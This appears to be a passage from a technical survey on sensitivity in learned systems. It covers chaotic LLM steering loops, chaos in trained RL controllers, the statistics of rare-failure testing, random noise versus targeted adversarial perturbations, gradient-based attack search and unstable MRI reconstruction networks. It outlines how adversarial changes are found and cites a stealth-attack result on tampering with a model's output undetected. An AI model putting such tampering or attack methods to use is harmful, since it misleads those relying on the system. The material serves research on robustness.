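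A system with 896 coordinates behaves so simply because it has very few growing directions. At three chaotic cells, Jones found one positive exponent, between 0.11 and 0.42, while the next three were all below −0.8. A random perturbation mostly misses the most sensitive direction, but this matters much less in the loop than in a single pass. In 896 dimensions, a random perturbation typically has about a thirtieth of its length along any given direction. At these exponents, the part along the growing direction increases 30-fold in roughly 8 to 31 steps, while the rest dies away.

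Jones used interval arithmetic to prove that some of the simulated periodic orbits exist. This method replaces each number in a calculation with a range that is certain to contain the true value, so rounding can't invalidate the result. He proved that the full model has an orbit of period 8 that attracts all sufficiently close states. At another setting, he proved that the model has two attracting orbits, one of period 2 and one of period 3. The same model with the same settings can therefore end up repeating either of two texts, depending on where the loop starts.

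The guaranteed neighbourhoods are extremely small. For the orbit of period 2, the guarantee covers starting differences of up to 2⁻⁶⁸¹, or about 10⁻²⁰⁵, far smaller than any rounding error in 64-bit arithmetic, so the evidence that these orbits withstand realistic perturbations still comes from simulation. An independent program rechecked the last part of the period-8 proof but did not repeat its largest calculations. No proof covers the chaotic cells, which were classified from long runs.

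### Whether chaos is rare in this loop

Jones chose every region for detailed study after looking at the scans, so the 30% figure is weak evidence about settings in general. Other regions had very different shares.

| Model | Steering strength | Temperature | Share of cells counted as chaotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, main region | 0.0625 to 0.0775 | within 0.68 to 0.91 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, wider region around it | 0.060 to 0.082 | 0.68 to 0.91 | 54% |
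| Qwen2.5-0.5B, broad plane | −0.12 to 0.12 | 0.1 to 2.0 | 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 to 0.12 | 1.3 to 1.9 | 21% |

Even in the broad plane, someone picking settings at random would have a 50% chance of hitting a chaotic cell within about 10 tries. That scan used only the exponent to identify chaos, which makes little difference. Chaos can also occur without steering. When Jones varied temperature alone, 11 of 14 models had chaotic stretches. In Qwen2.5-72B, however, steering produced only a narrow chaotic band, with six confirmed cells out of 1,024.

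Where chaos occurs depends on the prompt. Across 19 prompt variants, 6% to 15% of the broad plane was chaotic. Almost half of the cells were chaotic for at least one prompt, but only 3% were chaotic for at least half of the prompts. Temperature was a better guide, as the average share of chaotic cells peaked at 38% near a temperature of 1.4 and was below 1% at temperatures under about 0.3. A scan with one prompt therefore gives a fair idea of which temperatures are risky, but not of which exact settings are stable for another prompt.

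### From rounding differences to different text

Two runs of the same chaotic loop can diverge because of differences as small as the rounding changes caused by a different batch layout. Jones ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic cells of the small model twice each in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only the batch layout. The most probable tokens eventually differed between the two runs in 173 of the chaotic loops and 7 of the periodic ones. The chaotic runs separated at about the step predicted from their exponents. When he kept the batch layout fixed, repeated runs were bit-for-bit identical.

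The contrast disappears in BF16, where nearly all the loops, including the periodic ones, separated within one or two steps. This is probably because the coarser rounding makes the initial differences too large for a periodic orbit to absorb.

Jones tested the full Soft Thinking method, in which the context grows, on 256 school mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-7B. Switching from batches of 16 to batches of 8 changed 21% of the final answers. When he gave both runs the same recorded average tokens, which stopped differences from feeding back through the loop, only 6% changed. With ordinary greedy reasoning, which was far more accurate, the switch changed 2.3% of answers. When the Soft Thinking procedure fed back only the most probable token at each step, the switch changed 17.6%, which suggests that averaging is not the main cause.

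He then repeated the test with three models trained for reasoning. Almost all the changed answers came from problems where at least one run had reached its token limit. On problems that both runs finished, changing the batch layout altered 3 of 480 answers with Soft Thinking and none of 477 with ordinary sampling.

A loop can also be chaotic while its text repeats exactly. The loop with the exponent of 0.091 repeats the same seven tokens for at least 2,000 steps. Its state falls into seven separate groups, one for each token, and moves chaotically within each group without changing which token is most probable. At one position, the probability of the most probable token varies between 0.235 and 0.254. Two runs that stay at the same point in the seven-token cycle can differ by no more than the width of a group, so their separation should level off sooner than the 405 steps calculated above.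 Along one line of settings, 65 of 182 chaotic cells produced exactly repeating text, so anyone who monitored only the text would have classified them as periodic.

### Ordinary text generation

Jones does not claim that ordinary generation is chaotic in this sense. In ordinary generation, the context grows with every step, and each step selects a single token, which removes small differences. If two runs choose the same token, they receive exactly the same embedding for it and can then differ only in the information that attention brings in from earlier positions.

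*Chaos in reason* examined this case with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B under greedy decoding. The experiment added small random vectors to the embeddings of a prompt and tracked the distance between the hidden states of pairs of runs. The exponent was the slope of the logarithm of that distance over time. In about 90% of pairs, the two runs produced identical tokens at first, and during this phase the distance could shrink, making the exponent negative. Then one token differed, the distance jumped and the exponent became positive.

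A second experiment in the same work supports the idea that attention carries the hidden difference forward. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never separated. With very short attention windows, they separated almost at once. With intermediate windows, they never separated, because identical new tokens filled the window before the difference could change one. With long windows, which still included the altered prompt, the runs again separated after a delay.

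*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, by contrast, states that nobody has measured the Lyapunov exponent of text generation and lists this as an open problem. Its definition over K steps is

Λ_K = (1/K) ln σ_max(DF(x_(K−1)) · … · DF(x₀)),

where σ_max is the largest singular value. This is the growth rate of an infinitely small difference in the worst direction. The slope in *Chaos in reason* is a different quantity, because it uses differences of finite size and includes the jump when a token switches. For any fixed number of steps, a small enough perturbation would leave every token the same, barring an exact tie, so the jump would never enter the limit that defines the exponent. Only the first phase would count, and there the measured slope was negative.

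Small changes to a prompt do lead to different texts, but this divergence has not yet been shown to have a positive Lyapunov exponent in the strict sense. *Chaos in reason* notes that discrete tokens prevent a robust overall estimate, and uses the number of tokens before the first difference as a more reliable measure. The confusion about whether an exponent has been measured comes partly from a table in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, which lists the divergence of nearby generations as measured under the heading of Lyapunov exponents and cites both *Chaos in reason* and Jones. Jones measures a true exponent, but in a different loop from ordinary text generation. Measuring one for ordinary text first requires deciding how to differentiate a token choice, whose derivative is zero everywhere except at ties, where it is undefined.

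Feedback in ordinary generation can also make change less likely. Language models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase, and each repetition makes the next more probable. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* shows that the chance of leaving the loop at a given step is about e^(−Δ/T) at low temperature, where Δ is the gap between the repeated token's logit and that of its closest rival, and T is the temperature. With a gap of 5, the chance is about 0.7% at a temperature of 1 and 0.005% at a temperature of 0.5. In twelve loops from GPT-2, an older model, the dependence on temperature matched this formula to within 12%. The gap grew with each repetition and then levelled off. Leaving the loop is therefore always possible, but a modest drop in temperature can make it too rare to happen within a text of normal length.

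### Trained controllers

Robots and simulated bodies have continuous states, so the strict definition of the exponent applies to them more directly. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and its learned rule for choosing actions is called a policy. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, computed Lyapunov exponents for policies in seven simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart or making a two-legged figure walk. For each task, they trained three policies with each of SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, which were among the strongest training methods at the time. For each method and task, they followed small perturbations from 20 starting states over 1,000 steps.

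Without control, the exponent was zero in every task. In the three simplest tasks, SAC and TD3 made it negative, so small disturbances died out, while Dreamer V3 made it slightly positive. In the four walking and running tasks, all three methods made it positive. The sum of all the exponents was negative, so the trajectories separated but stayed within a bounded region. In one example, Young and Pugeault changed the starting angle of a walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees. After about 50 steps its movements were clearly different, and so was the total reward.

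The reward can be stable even when the state is chaotic. Young and Pugeault calculated a separate exponent for the reward, and in the simple tasks it was negative even for Dreamer V3, because the cart and pole moved unpredictably within a region where every position earned a high reward. In the walking and running tasks the reward exponent was also positive, and some tiny disturbances greatly reduced the total reward of a policy that did well on average. An attacker, or an opponent trained for the purpose, could choose disturbances that keep the system on its worst trajectories.

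Chaos also affects how the total reward responds to changes in the policy itself. The total is usually a discounted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, in which the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Suppose a small change ε in the policy alters the reward at step t by about ε·e^(λt). After discounting, that step contributes

ε · (γe^λ)^t.

If λ is less than −ln γ, the expression in brackets is below 1, the contributions shrink, and their sum is proportional to ε. If λ is greater than −ln γ, the contributions grow until the old and new trajectories are completely different, at about t = ln(1/ε)/λ. By then the discount has fallen to

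γ^t = ε^a, with a = −ln γ / λ,

so the total changes by something like ε^a instead of ε. Since a is less than 1, the ratio of the change in reward to the change in policy grows without limit as ε shrinks. The total reward is then a fractal function of the policy, with jagged detail at every scale. Young and Pugeault credit the proof to earlier work by Wang and colleagues.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. At an exponent of 0.1, a is about 0.1, and shrinking a policy change by a factor of a million reduces its possible effect on the total reward by only a factor of four. The formula gives an upper limit, so the reward may vary more smoothly in places. Still, a good test result for one version of such a policy is weak evidence about a version that differs by a single training update.

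As a remedy, Young and Pugeault added a term to Dreamer V3's training loss that estimates how fast nearby states separate. They report that this made the policies less chaotic and more resistant to sensor noise.

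## Why test sets and random noise miss sensitive regimes

Testers mostly check a learned system either by running it on a sample of ordinary inputs and counting the mistakes, or by adding random noise to those inputs and seeing whether the answers change. A sample can miss a sensitive regime because few inputs lie in it. Random noise can miss one even at an input where a tiny change would flip the answer, because hardly any random change points in a direction that flips it.

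### How many tests a rare failure takes

Suppose a system fails on a share p of its inputs, and a tester draws N inputs independently from the same distribution. Each input passes with probability 1 − p, so the chance of seeing no failure at all is

(1 − p)^N.

If p is 1 in 100,000, even a run of 100,000 tests has a 37% chance of showing nothing.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate after N tests without a failure. Setting (1 − p)^N equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/N, all N tests would pass less than 5% of the time, so 3/N is the 95% upper limit. A perfect score on 1,000 questions is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million requests. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the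 limit rises to about 4.7/N, and reaching 1 in 100,000 takes about 470,000 tests.

Measuring a small failure rate takes far more tests than ruling out a larger one. Kim, Gu and colleagues work this out in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), where "five nines" means succeeding 99.999% of the time. The standard error of a measured failure rate is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the true rate and N is the number of tests. Measuring a rate of 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 10⁻⁶ requires about 10⁻⁵/10⁻¹², or ten million, tests. These would produce roughly 100 failures, give or take 10. Ten million answers from a large language model are expensive, so researchers look for cheaper estimators.

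These formulas assume that the tests are independent and that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. If a failing region is 100 times as common in use as in the test, the true limit could be 100 times as high. Rerunning the same questions doesn't help, because it adds no new inputs.

Fixed test questions can miss failures that cluster on particular inputs. Kim and colleagues found such clusters when they gave three language models school mathematics problems in which the numbers could vary. A small set of numbers accounted for most of the failures. In one problem, about 82% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures came from particular values, such as those that required multiplying 35 by 43. A benchmark that includes this problem with only one set of numbers would probably miss these failures. Models with nearly the same benchmark accuracy also had substantially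 different failure rates.

The same applies to sensitive inputs, with p as the share of inputs in the sensitive regime. The tester also has the problem of recognising a sensitive input, because the system can still answer it correctly.

### Averages and worst cases

The average sensitivity limits how common very sensitive inputs can be. Sensitivity is never negative, so if its mean is m, at most one input in k can have a sensitivity of km or more, because a larger share would push the mean above m on its own. This is Markov's inequality. For example, if the mean is 2, at most one input in 1,000 can have a sensitivity of 2,000 or more.

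The average doesn't limit the worst case. If one input in a billion had a sensitivity of a billion, it would add only 1 to the mean. The steep sigmoid f(x) = sigmoid(1000(x − 4)) has a mean slope of 0.000134, so the inequality implies that at most 134 inputs in a million have a slope above 1, and the actual number is about 1.8. But a function with the same mean slope could be a thousand times steeper at its maximum, over a narrower band.

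Robustness to noise has a similar asymmetry. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, distinguish two measures for image classifiers. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a classifier still gives the right answer after a random perturbation of limited size:

PR(x, γ) = P(f(x + δ) = y),

where y is the right answer and δ is random with a length of at most γ. Adversarial robustness depends on whether any perturbation within that limit leads to a wrong answer. If there is none, the probabilistic robustness is 100%. The reverse inference fails, because a probabilistic robustness of 99.99% leaves one perturbation in 10,000 that someone could find by searching.

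Zhang and colleagues trained 229 classifiers with 13 methods. Training against worst-case perturbations usually improved robustness to both random and worst-case perturbations. Methods designed for random perturbations gave higher accuracy on unaltered images but somewhat lower worst-case robustness. A newer method, from *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), made classifiers more robust to random perturbations than competing methods did on two standard image collections, but slightly less robust to worst-case perturbations than ordinary adversarial training did. Better performance under random noise therefore does not show that worst-case robustness has improved.

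*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes training for robustness to most perturbations instead of all, which takes much less computation and loses less accuracy. This is reasonable if the perturbations the system meets in use are random, but less so if an attacker chooses them.

### Random noise in high dimensions

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, a paper revised in 2024, calculate how unlikely random noise is to find a nearby decision boundary. Suppose an input with n coordinates lies at distance ε from a flat boundary. A tester adds noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius δ around the input, where δ is larger than ε. By their Theorem 1, the noise crosses the boundary with probability at most

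½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

The proof needs only a little geometry. The perturbations that cross the boundary form a cap, which is the piece of the ball that the boundary slices off. The flat face of the cap has radius √(δ² − ε²). A second ball with this radius, centred on the middle of the face, contains the whole cap in one of its halves. The volume of a ball in n dimensions is proportional to the nth power of its radius, so the cap takes up at most

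½ · (√(δ² − ε²)/δ)^n

of the original ball, which equals the bound in the theorem.

Because n is in the exponent, a modest difference in radius makes a huge difference in volume. If the noise is five times as long as the distance to the boundary, the bound is 48% in two dimensions but about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, where n is 3,072. For the same image, the bound is about 1 in 10 million if the noise is ten times as long as the distance, and about 1% if it is 20 times as long.

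It helps to look at how far noise moves the input in the one direction that matters. In n dimensions, a random perturbation of length L typically moves the input by only L/√n along any given direction. The square root of 3,072 is about 55, so noise five times as long as the distance to the boundary typically covers about a tenth of the way there, and half the time it goes away from the boundary. The useful number is

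k = ε√n / L,

which is the distance to the boundary divided by the noise's typical movement towards or away from it. If k is 1, about 16% of perturbations cross a flat boundary. At k = 2.3 the share is 1%, at k = 3.3 it is 1 in 2,000, and at k = 6 it is 1 in a billion. Noise five times as long as the distance has a k of 11 in 3,072 dimensions.

Language model inputs have even more dimensions. A prompt of 100 tokens, each represented by 4,096 numbers, has about 410,000 coordinates, so random noise added to all the embeddings typically moves the prompt in any one direction by about 1/640 of the noise's total length.

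Neither the theorem nor k involves the function's slope. Sutton and colleagues point out that adversarial perturbations can exist without a large Jacobian if the margin is small. A tester who measured only slopes could therefore wrongly consider such a classifier safe.

They also use a simple model to show that an accurate classifier can have nearly all its inputs close to the boundary. The inputs of two classes come from two balls of radius 1, whose centres are a distance 2ε apart, and the classifier separates them with a plane halfway between the centres. Let ε be 0.05 and n be 10,000, and let the inputs be uniform within each ball. Their theorems then give the following figures:

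- The classifier is wrong about at most 2 inputs in a million.
- For all but 2 inputs in a million, some change of length 0.1 or less leads to a wrong answer.
- Random noise of up to length 0.5 leads to a wrong answer in at most 0.4% of cases.

The classifier is highly accurate even though the balls overlap almost completely, because in 10,000 dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies within a few hundredths of any plane through its centre. Almost every input is therefore about 0.05 from the boundary, on the correct side. Although real images don't fill balls uniformly, the model is proof that high accuracy, resistance to noise and vulnerability to small targeted changes can occur together, even when the classifier is the best possible one for its task.

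### Measurements on image classifiers

Sutton and colleagues tested this on standard image collections, including CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and aeroplanes. They trained a separate network to distinguish each pair of classes. For every image that a network classified correctly, they computed the gradient of the loss once and moved the image in that direction in up to 256 steps, until the network's answer changed or the perturbation reached length 5. For each image where the answer changed, they then tried 2,000 random perturbations, drawn from balls with radii of 2, 5 and 10 times the length of the successful perturbation. They counted an image as flipped by noise if any of these random perturbations changed the network's answer.

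They tested two existing networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives the results for test images. In the first three rows, each figure is a median over several pairs of classes.

| Image collection | Numbers per image | Flipped by a targeted change | Of those, flipped by noise up to 2× as long | Up to 5× | Up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
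| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | not measured | not measured | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.07% | not measured | not measured | 1.4% |

The targeted changes were small. With pixel values from 0 to 1, their average length on CIFAR-10 was between 0.35 and 1.47, depending on the pair of classes. A change of length 1, spread evenly over the image, would alter each value by 0.018, less than 5 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. In practice the changes were concentrated in fewer pixels. Test accuracy did not reveal the problem, since the median network classified 95.80% of its test images correctly.

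Random noise exposed far fewer sensitive images than the targeted changes did, but many more than the theorem's upper bound for flat boundaries. On CIFAR-10, with noise up to five times as long as the distance, that bound implies about 6 × 10⁻²⁵ flips per image in 2,000 attempts, but the measured share of sensitive images was 2.57%.

One likely reason is that the attack overestimated the distance to the boundary. It followed a single straight line, so the boundary could have been closer in another direction. If the true distance was 0.3 times the recorded one, k falls from 11 to 3.3, and we would expect about one flip in 2,000 attempts. With noise ten times as long as the recorded distance, the true distance would only have to be about 0.6 times the recorded one to give the same flip rate. Large overestimates are presumably less common than small ones, which would fit the rise from 2.57%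 to 40.57%. Another reason is that real boundaries curve, and a boundary that bends around an image gives random noise more places to cross.

Boundaries can also curve the other way. With 784 numbers per image and noise ten times as long as the distance to the boundary, k is 2.8. Each perturbation should then have about a 0.25% chance of crossing a flat boundary, so 2,000 of them should flip almost every image at least once. On Fashion-MNIST, they flipped only 57.43% of images at least once. Overestimated distances can't explain this, because a closer boundary would be easier to cross. For many of these images, the region of wrong answers must be narrower than a flat boundary would make it, so noise is even less likely to land in it.

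These networks are old (VGG19 dates from 2014, ResNet50 from 2015, and the others are simplified versions of VGG), so the measurements don't show how large the gap is in newer ones. *PRBench* includes vision transformers, a newer type of network. Its results suggest only that testers still have to measure robustness to random perturbations and worst-case robustness separately, since training for the first alone can reduce the second.

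### When noise reveals nearby errors

At first sight, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, come to the opposite conclusion. They argue that a classifier's error rate in random noise predicts how close the nearest adversarial example is. Their noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. If the boundary is flat and the classifier is wrong about a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, the distance to the boundary is

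d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For μ = 1% it is −2.33. With σ = 0.1, the nearest error is therefore about 0.23 away. In 3,072 dimensions, the noisy copies are typically at a distance of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54. A 1% error rate at this distance implies an error about 24 times closer.

Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each test image, they measured the noise level at which the classifier was wrong 1% of the time and used gradient search to find the nearest error they could. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. The main exception was an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, whose errors were somewhat farther away than predicted.

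For one ImageNet picture of a panda, random noise gave a good estimate of the distance to one kind of error but missed another kind that was much closer. At σ = 0.08, the classifier labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle. The formula put the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong answer found one at only 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance, where the classifier labeled the picture as an indri, a kind of lemur.

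The two papers' results are compatible because the noise they use differs greatly in length relative to the recorded distance. In the experiments of Sutton and colleagues, the noise is five times as long as that distance, and k is 11. In the example with the 1% error rate, it is 24 times as long, and k is 2.3. If the boundary is roughly flat, a few thousand noisy copies will usually reveal the boundary when k is below about 3 and practically never when k is above 6.

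A tester can lower k by using larger noise, but ordinary classifiers make many mistakes when the noise is heavy. Suppose 2,000 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image produce no error. By the 3/N rule, the error rate is then at most 0.15%, which puts a flat boundary at least 2.97σ away. To rule out an error within a distance of 0.5, σ has to be about 0.17, which is heavy noise when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Even a network that Ford and colleagues trained on noisy images with σ = 0.15 classified only 77.5% of test images correctly in the same noise. Testing more copies helps little, since ten million would raise the excluded distance only from 2.97σ to 4.99σ.

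Without the assumption of a flat boundary, the error rate in noise gives only an upper bound on the typical distance to the nearest error. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a classifier is wrong about a share μ of noisy images (less than half), the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), whatever the shape of the boundary. Errors in noise therefore prove that most noisy images have an error nearby, but finding no errors does not prove that the nearest one is far away, because narrow regions of wrong answers can take up almost no volume.

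Ford and colleagues use the inequality to calculate that, with σ = 0.6, the error rate must be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest errors to be more than 5 away. By the 3/N rule, confirming such a rate would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ tests without a failure.

Sutton and colleagues give an example in which noise works well. Two classes fill the two halves of a ball and touch along the flat face between them. When the number of dimensions, n, is large, most inputs are only about 1/√n from this face. The distance to the boundary shrinks with n as fast as the noise's typical movement does, so k stays the same. Noise with the same radius as the ball flips the classification of about a quarter of the inputs, whether the ball has 100 dimensions or 100,000. But if a gap of fixed width separates the two halves, the chance of a flip falls exponentially with n. A margin between the classes makes ordinary inputs more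 stable, but random noise then rarely finds the sensitive directions that remain.

Testing with noise is also an easy way to check claims of robustness. Ford and colleagues examined several published defences against adversarial examples that had merely made gradients useless to an attacker, and none had improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. But a model that resists small worst-case changes can still do poorly in noise. One such classifier of handwritten digits was right 78.2% of the time at σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary classifier. It had apparently learned to round pixels to black or white, which helps against small changes but not large ones.

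The papers also report different results for noise as a remedy. Ford and colleagues report that training on noisy images moderately improved resistance to small worst-case changes. Sutton and colleagues found no significant reduction in the share of images whose classification a targeted change could flip, and a large drop in accuracy. Part of the difference may come from what they measured. Training could move the boundary somewhat farther from the images but leave it close enough that an attack trying changes up to length 5 could still cross it.

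(Some certification methods also use added noise, but they give a guarantee for the majority vote over many noisy copies, not for the original classifier's single answer.)

### Ordinary changes that noise does not resemble

Even without an attacker, file compression can change an input in ways that random noise almost never does. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet classifier whose training had included noisy images. When they added strong Gaussian noise to the test images, it classified about 57% of them correctly. On the published version of the same test, in which the noisy images had gone through JPEG compression, accuracy fell to 10%, although people can hardly see the difference.

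Training a model to resist one kind of change can make it more sensitive to another. Adversarial training and training with noise both made CIFAR-10 classifiers more robust to noise. But on images with severely reduced contrast, the adversarially trained classifier was right only 55% of the time, compared with about 86% for the ordinarily trained one.

In an example that doesn't involve images, *ACTS* (2026) tests programs that try to identify which encryption method produced a file. One of them is a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Ten random byte changes altered 8.6% of its predictions, while sixteen zero bytes altered 76.1% when placed at the start of the file and 71.4% when placed at the end. The chance that sixteen random bytes are all zero is 1 in 2¹²⁸, so random changes would almost certainly never have revealed this sensitivity.

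A language model's simple rule, based only on file size, gave the same predictions after all these alterations but was much less accurate than the random forest.

### Limits that more data does not remove

With enough tests, a tester can find any failure that has a positive probability. Sensitivity is harder to detect, because a network can classify every available example correctly and still be unstable at those same examples. Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* that for some data distributions, a tester cannot use accuracy to distinguish a stable network from an unstable one.

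In their distributions, inputs with different labels are at least a fixed distance apart, so the task is unambiguous. For any training and test data from such a distribution, there are two networks with the same architecture that both classify every example correctly. One network's answers stay the same under all sufficiently small changes to the examples, while the other is unstable at nearly half of the examples. With 10,000 examples, the second network is unstable at 4,500 or more with probability at least 1 − e⁻⁵⁰.

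The instability arises because the second network's decision boundary runs through the data. For example, a network might answer yes within a cube, including its surface, and no everywhere else, and correctly classify many yes examples that lie at the cube's corners. A small random step from a corner stays inside the cube only if every coordinate moves inwards, which in n dimensions has a chance of 1 in 2ⁿ. When n is large, almost any small change to these examples therefore flips the answer. A slightly larger cube would give the same answers on the data and be stable, but a training procedure that only counts errors would score the two cubes equally.

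Random noise would expose this kind of instability immediately, unlike the kind in the experiments with targeted changes. The test set misses this instability because all its examples are unperturbed.

The weights of the two networks can be arbitrarily close. The last step of each network only checks whether a score is negative, so dividing every score by a million does not change the answers. For the same reason, a small Lipschitz constant for the score gives no protection, because the safe distance it guarantees is zero on the boundary, where the score margin is zero.

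Testing the stability of each example would reveal the difference between the two networks, but it wouldn't guarantee stability on future inputs. The theorem includes distributions on which a network is unstable at a new example with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. With n = 20, that is about 1 in 2 million, so 10,000 examples have a 99.5% chance of all being stable. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the number of examples needed for a reliable check grows exponentially with n.

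*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2025) proves a related theorem about networks whose numbers of layers and neurons are fixed in advance. For certain tasks and distributions, some network of the given size classifies all the training and validation data correctly, but every network of that size, however one trains it, misclassifies at least q of the examples after an arbitrarily small change to at most two coordinates. Adversarial training doesn't prevent this, since it also produces a network of the same size. A stable and accurate network exists for the same data, but its size has to depend on the data.

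More data makes the guarantee worse. If P is the product of the layer widths, with 1 added to each, the theorem needs at least C · (qP)^(3/2) examples, where C is a constant. (It also needs a minimum number that depends on the desired confidence.) Solving for q gives

q ≈ (number of examples / C)^(2/3) / P.

A thousand times as many examples thus guarantee a hundred times as many unstable ones.

The two theorems are compatible because they apply to different kinds of data, even though the earlier one provides a stable network with the same architecture as the unstable one. In the earlier theorem, inputs with different labels are a fixed distance apart. In the later one, the guaranteed separation shrinks as the number of examples grows, so the network has to make finer distinctions, and eventually a network of fixed size cannot make them stably.

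The theorems rule out a general argument that accuracy implies stability, however large the data set, but they don't show that any particular network in use today has to be unstable. Both concern distributions built for the proof, and the numbers in the later theorem are far from those used in practice. For a network with ten hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, P is about 10³⁰, so the theorem guarantees a single unstable example only for data sets of about 10⁴⁵ examples, times the unknown constant.

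A fixed test set also can't show that nobody has tampered with a model. Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2023) prove in *The feasibility and inevitability of stealth attacks* that, under certain conditions, someone with access to a model can alter its output on one chosen input without changing its results on a fixed validation set, even if they haven't seen that set. Comparing the model's files with a trusted copy would reveal such a change, because this check doesn't depend on the choice of test inputs.

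## Searching for sensitive inputs with gradients and model disagreement

A tester with access to a network's weights can search for sensitive inputs directly instead of sampling inputs until one turns up. This targeted search starts from an ordinary input and uses optimisation, usually by following a gradient, to look for a nearby input at which the output changes greatly or the network fails. If nobody knows the right output, the tester can search for inputs on which two systems disagree.

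### How gradient search works

The tester chooses a quantity S to maximise, such as the change in output, the loss or an estimate of the system's uncertainty. The tester also sets a limit ε on the length of the perturbation δ. The search then runs as follows:

1. Start with a small random δ.
2. Compute the gradient of S(x + δ) with respect to δ and move δ a short step in that direction.
3. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it back to length ε. This step is the projection.
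4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then begin again from another random δ and keep the worst result.

A gradient gives the slope along every input coordinate and takes roughly as much computation as a few forward passes. Suppose a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels lies 0.3 away from a flat decision boundary. Ten steps of length 0.03 along the gradient reach the boundary. Random noise would typically have to be about 55 times as long as this path to move the image equally far toward the boundary. If the boundary curves, the search can adjust because it recomputes the gradient at every step.

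The search fails where the gradient is zero. For example, the steep sigmoid f(x) = sigmoid(1000(x − 4)) has a slope of about 1000 · e^(−1000) at x = 3. A computer rounds this to zero, so a search starting there never moves, although the step in the output is only 1 away. If the tester maximises the raw score 1000(x − 4) instead, the slope is 1000 everywhere and the search succeeds immediately. Gradients can also mislead the search, as with some published defences that looked robust only because they made gradients useless to an attacker.

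A search can also get stuck on a local optimum, a small peak with a higher one elsewhere. Restarting helps if enough starting points lead to the higher peak. If 1% of them do, 20 starts have an 18% chance of finding it, and about 300 are needed for a 95% chance. The search has an advantage over random testing because far more starting points can lead to a failing region than lie inside it, but the tester doesn't know what share of them do.

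Text adds another difficulty because a token can't change by a small amount. The tester can use the gradient to pick promising replacements, but has to try them to see their effect.

If a search finds a highly sensitive input, anyone can confirm the result by running the system on that input. Failing to find one proves little, because the largest change the search found is only a lower bound on the worst case.

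### Reconstructing medical images

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner measures spatial frequencies of an image instead of pixels. To save time, it usually skips many of them, and a program reconstructs the image from the rest. If x is the true image, the measurements are

y = Ax + e,

where A is a known matrix, e is noise and y has fewer numbers than x. Many images fit the same measurements, so the program needs a rule for choosing among them. Total-variation minimisation, a classical method, chooses the image with the least total change between neighbouring pixels. Neural networks learn their preferences from earlier scans.

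Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six networks that reconstruct MRI and computed tomography (CT) images. For a network f, they searched for a small change r to the image that made ‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖ large. They also ran two tests without a search, adding card symbols and letters to the images in one and varying the number of measurements in the other. The table summarises the results, with a dash where the paper's main text describes none.

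| Network | Scan | After a tiny searched change | Added symbols and letters | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep MRI | Heart MRI | Severe artefacts, some plausible | Preserved | Better images |
| AUTOMAP | Brain MRI | Noisy image, a detail disappears | Preserved | Not possible |
| MRI-VN | Knee MRI | Misleading artefacts | Moderate loss | No improvement |
| Med 50 | CT | Severe artefacts | – | Worse images |
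| Ell 50 | CT, trained on ellipses | – | Lost completely | Much worse images |
| DAGAN | Brain MRI | – | Badly blurred | Worse images |

A smaller change can be more dangerous than a larger one if the result looks believable. The strongest perturbation turned Deep MRI's output into an image that any clinician would reject, while a weaker one, invisible to the eye, produced a wrong image that looked believable. AUTOMAP's output looked noisy, which is common in MRI, but it was missing a small heart that Antun and colleagues had drawn into the brain image.

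Classical methods still reconstructed the images well from the perturbed data, so the data still contained enough information. But this doesn't show that the classical methods are stable, because the search optimised each perturbation against a network, not against those methods.

### Why accurate reconstruction can require sensitivity

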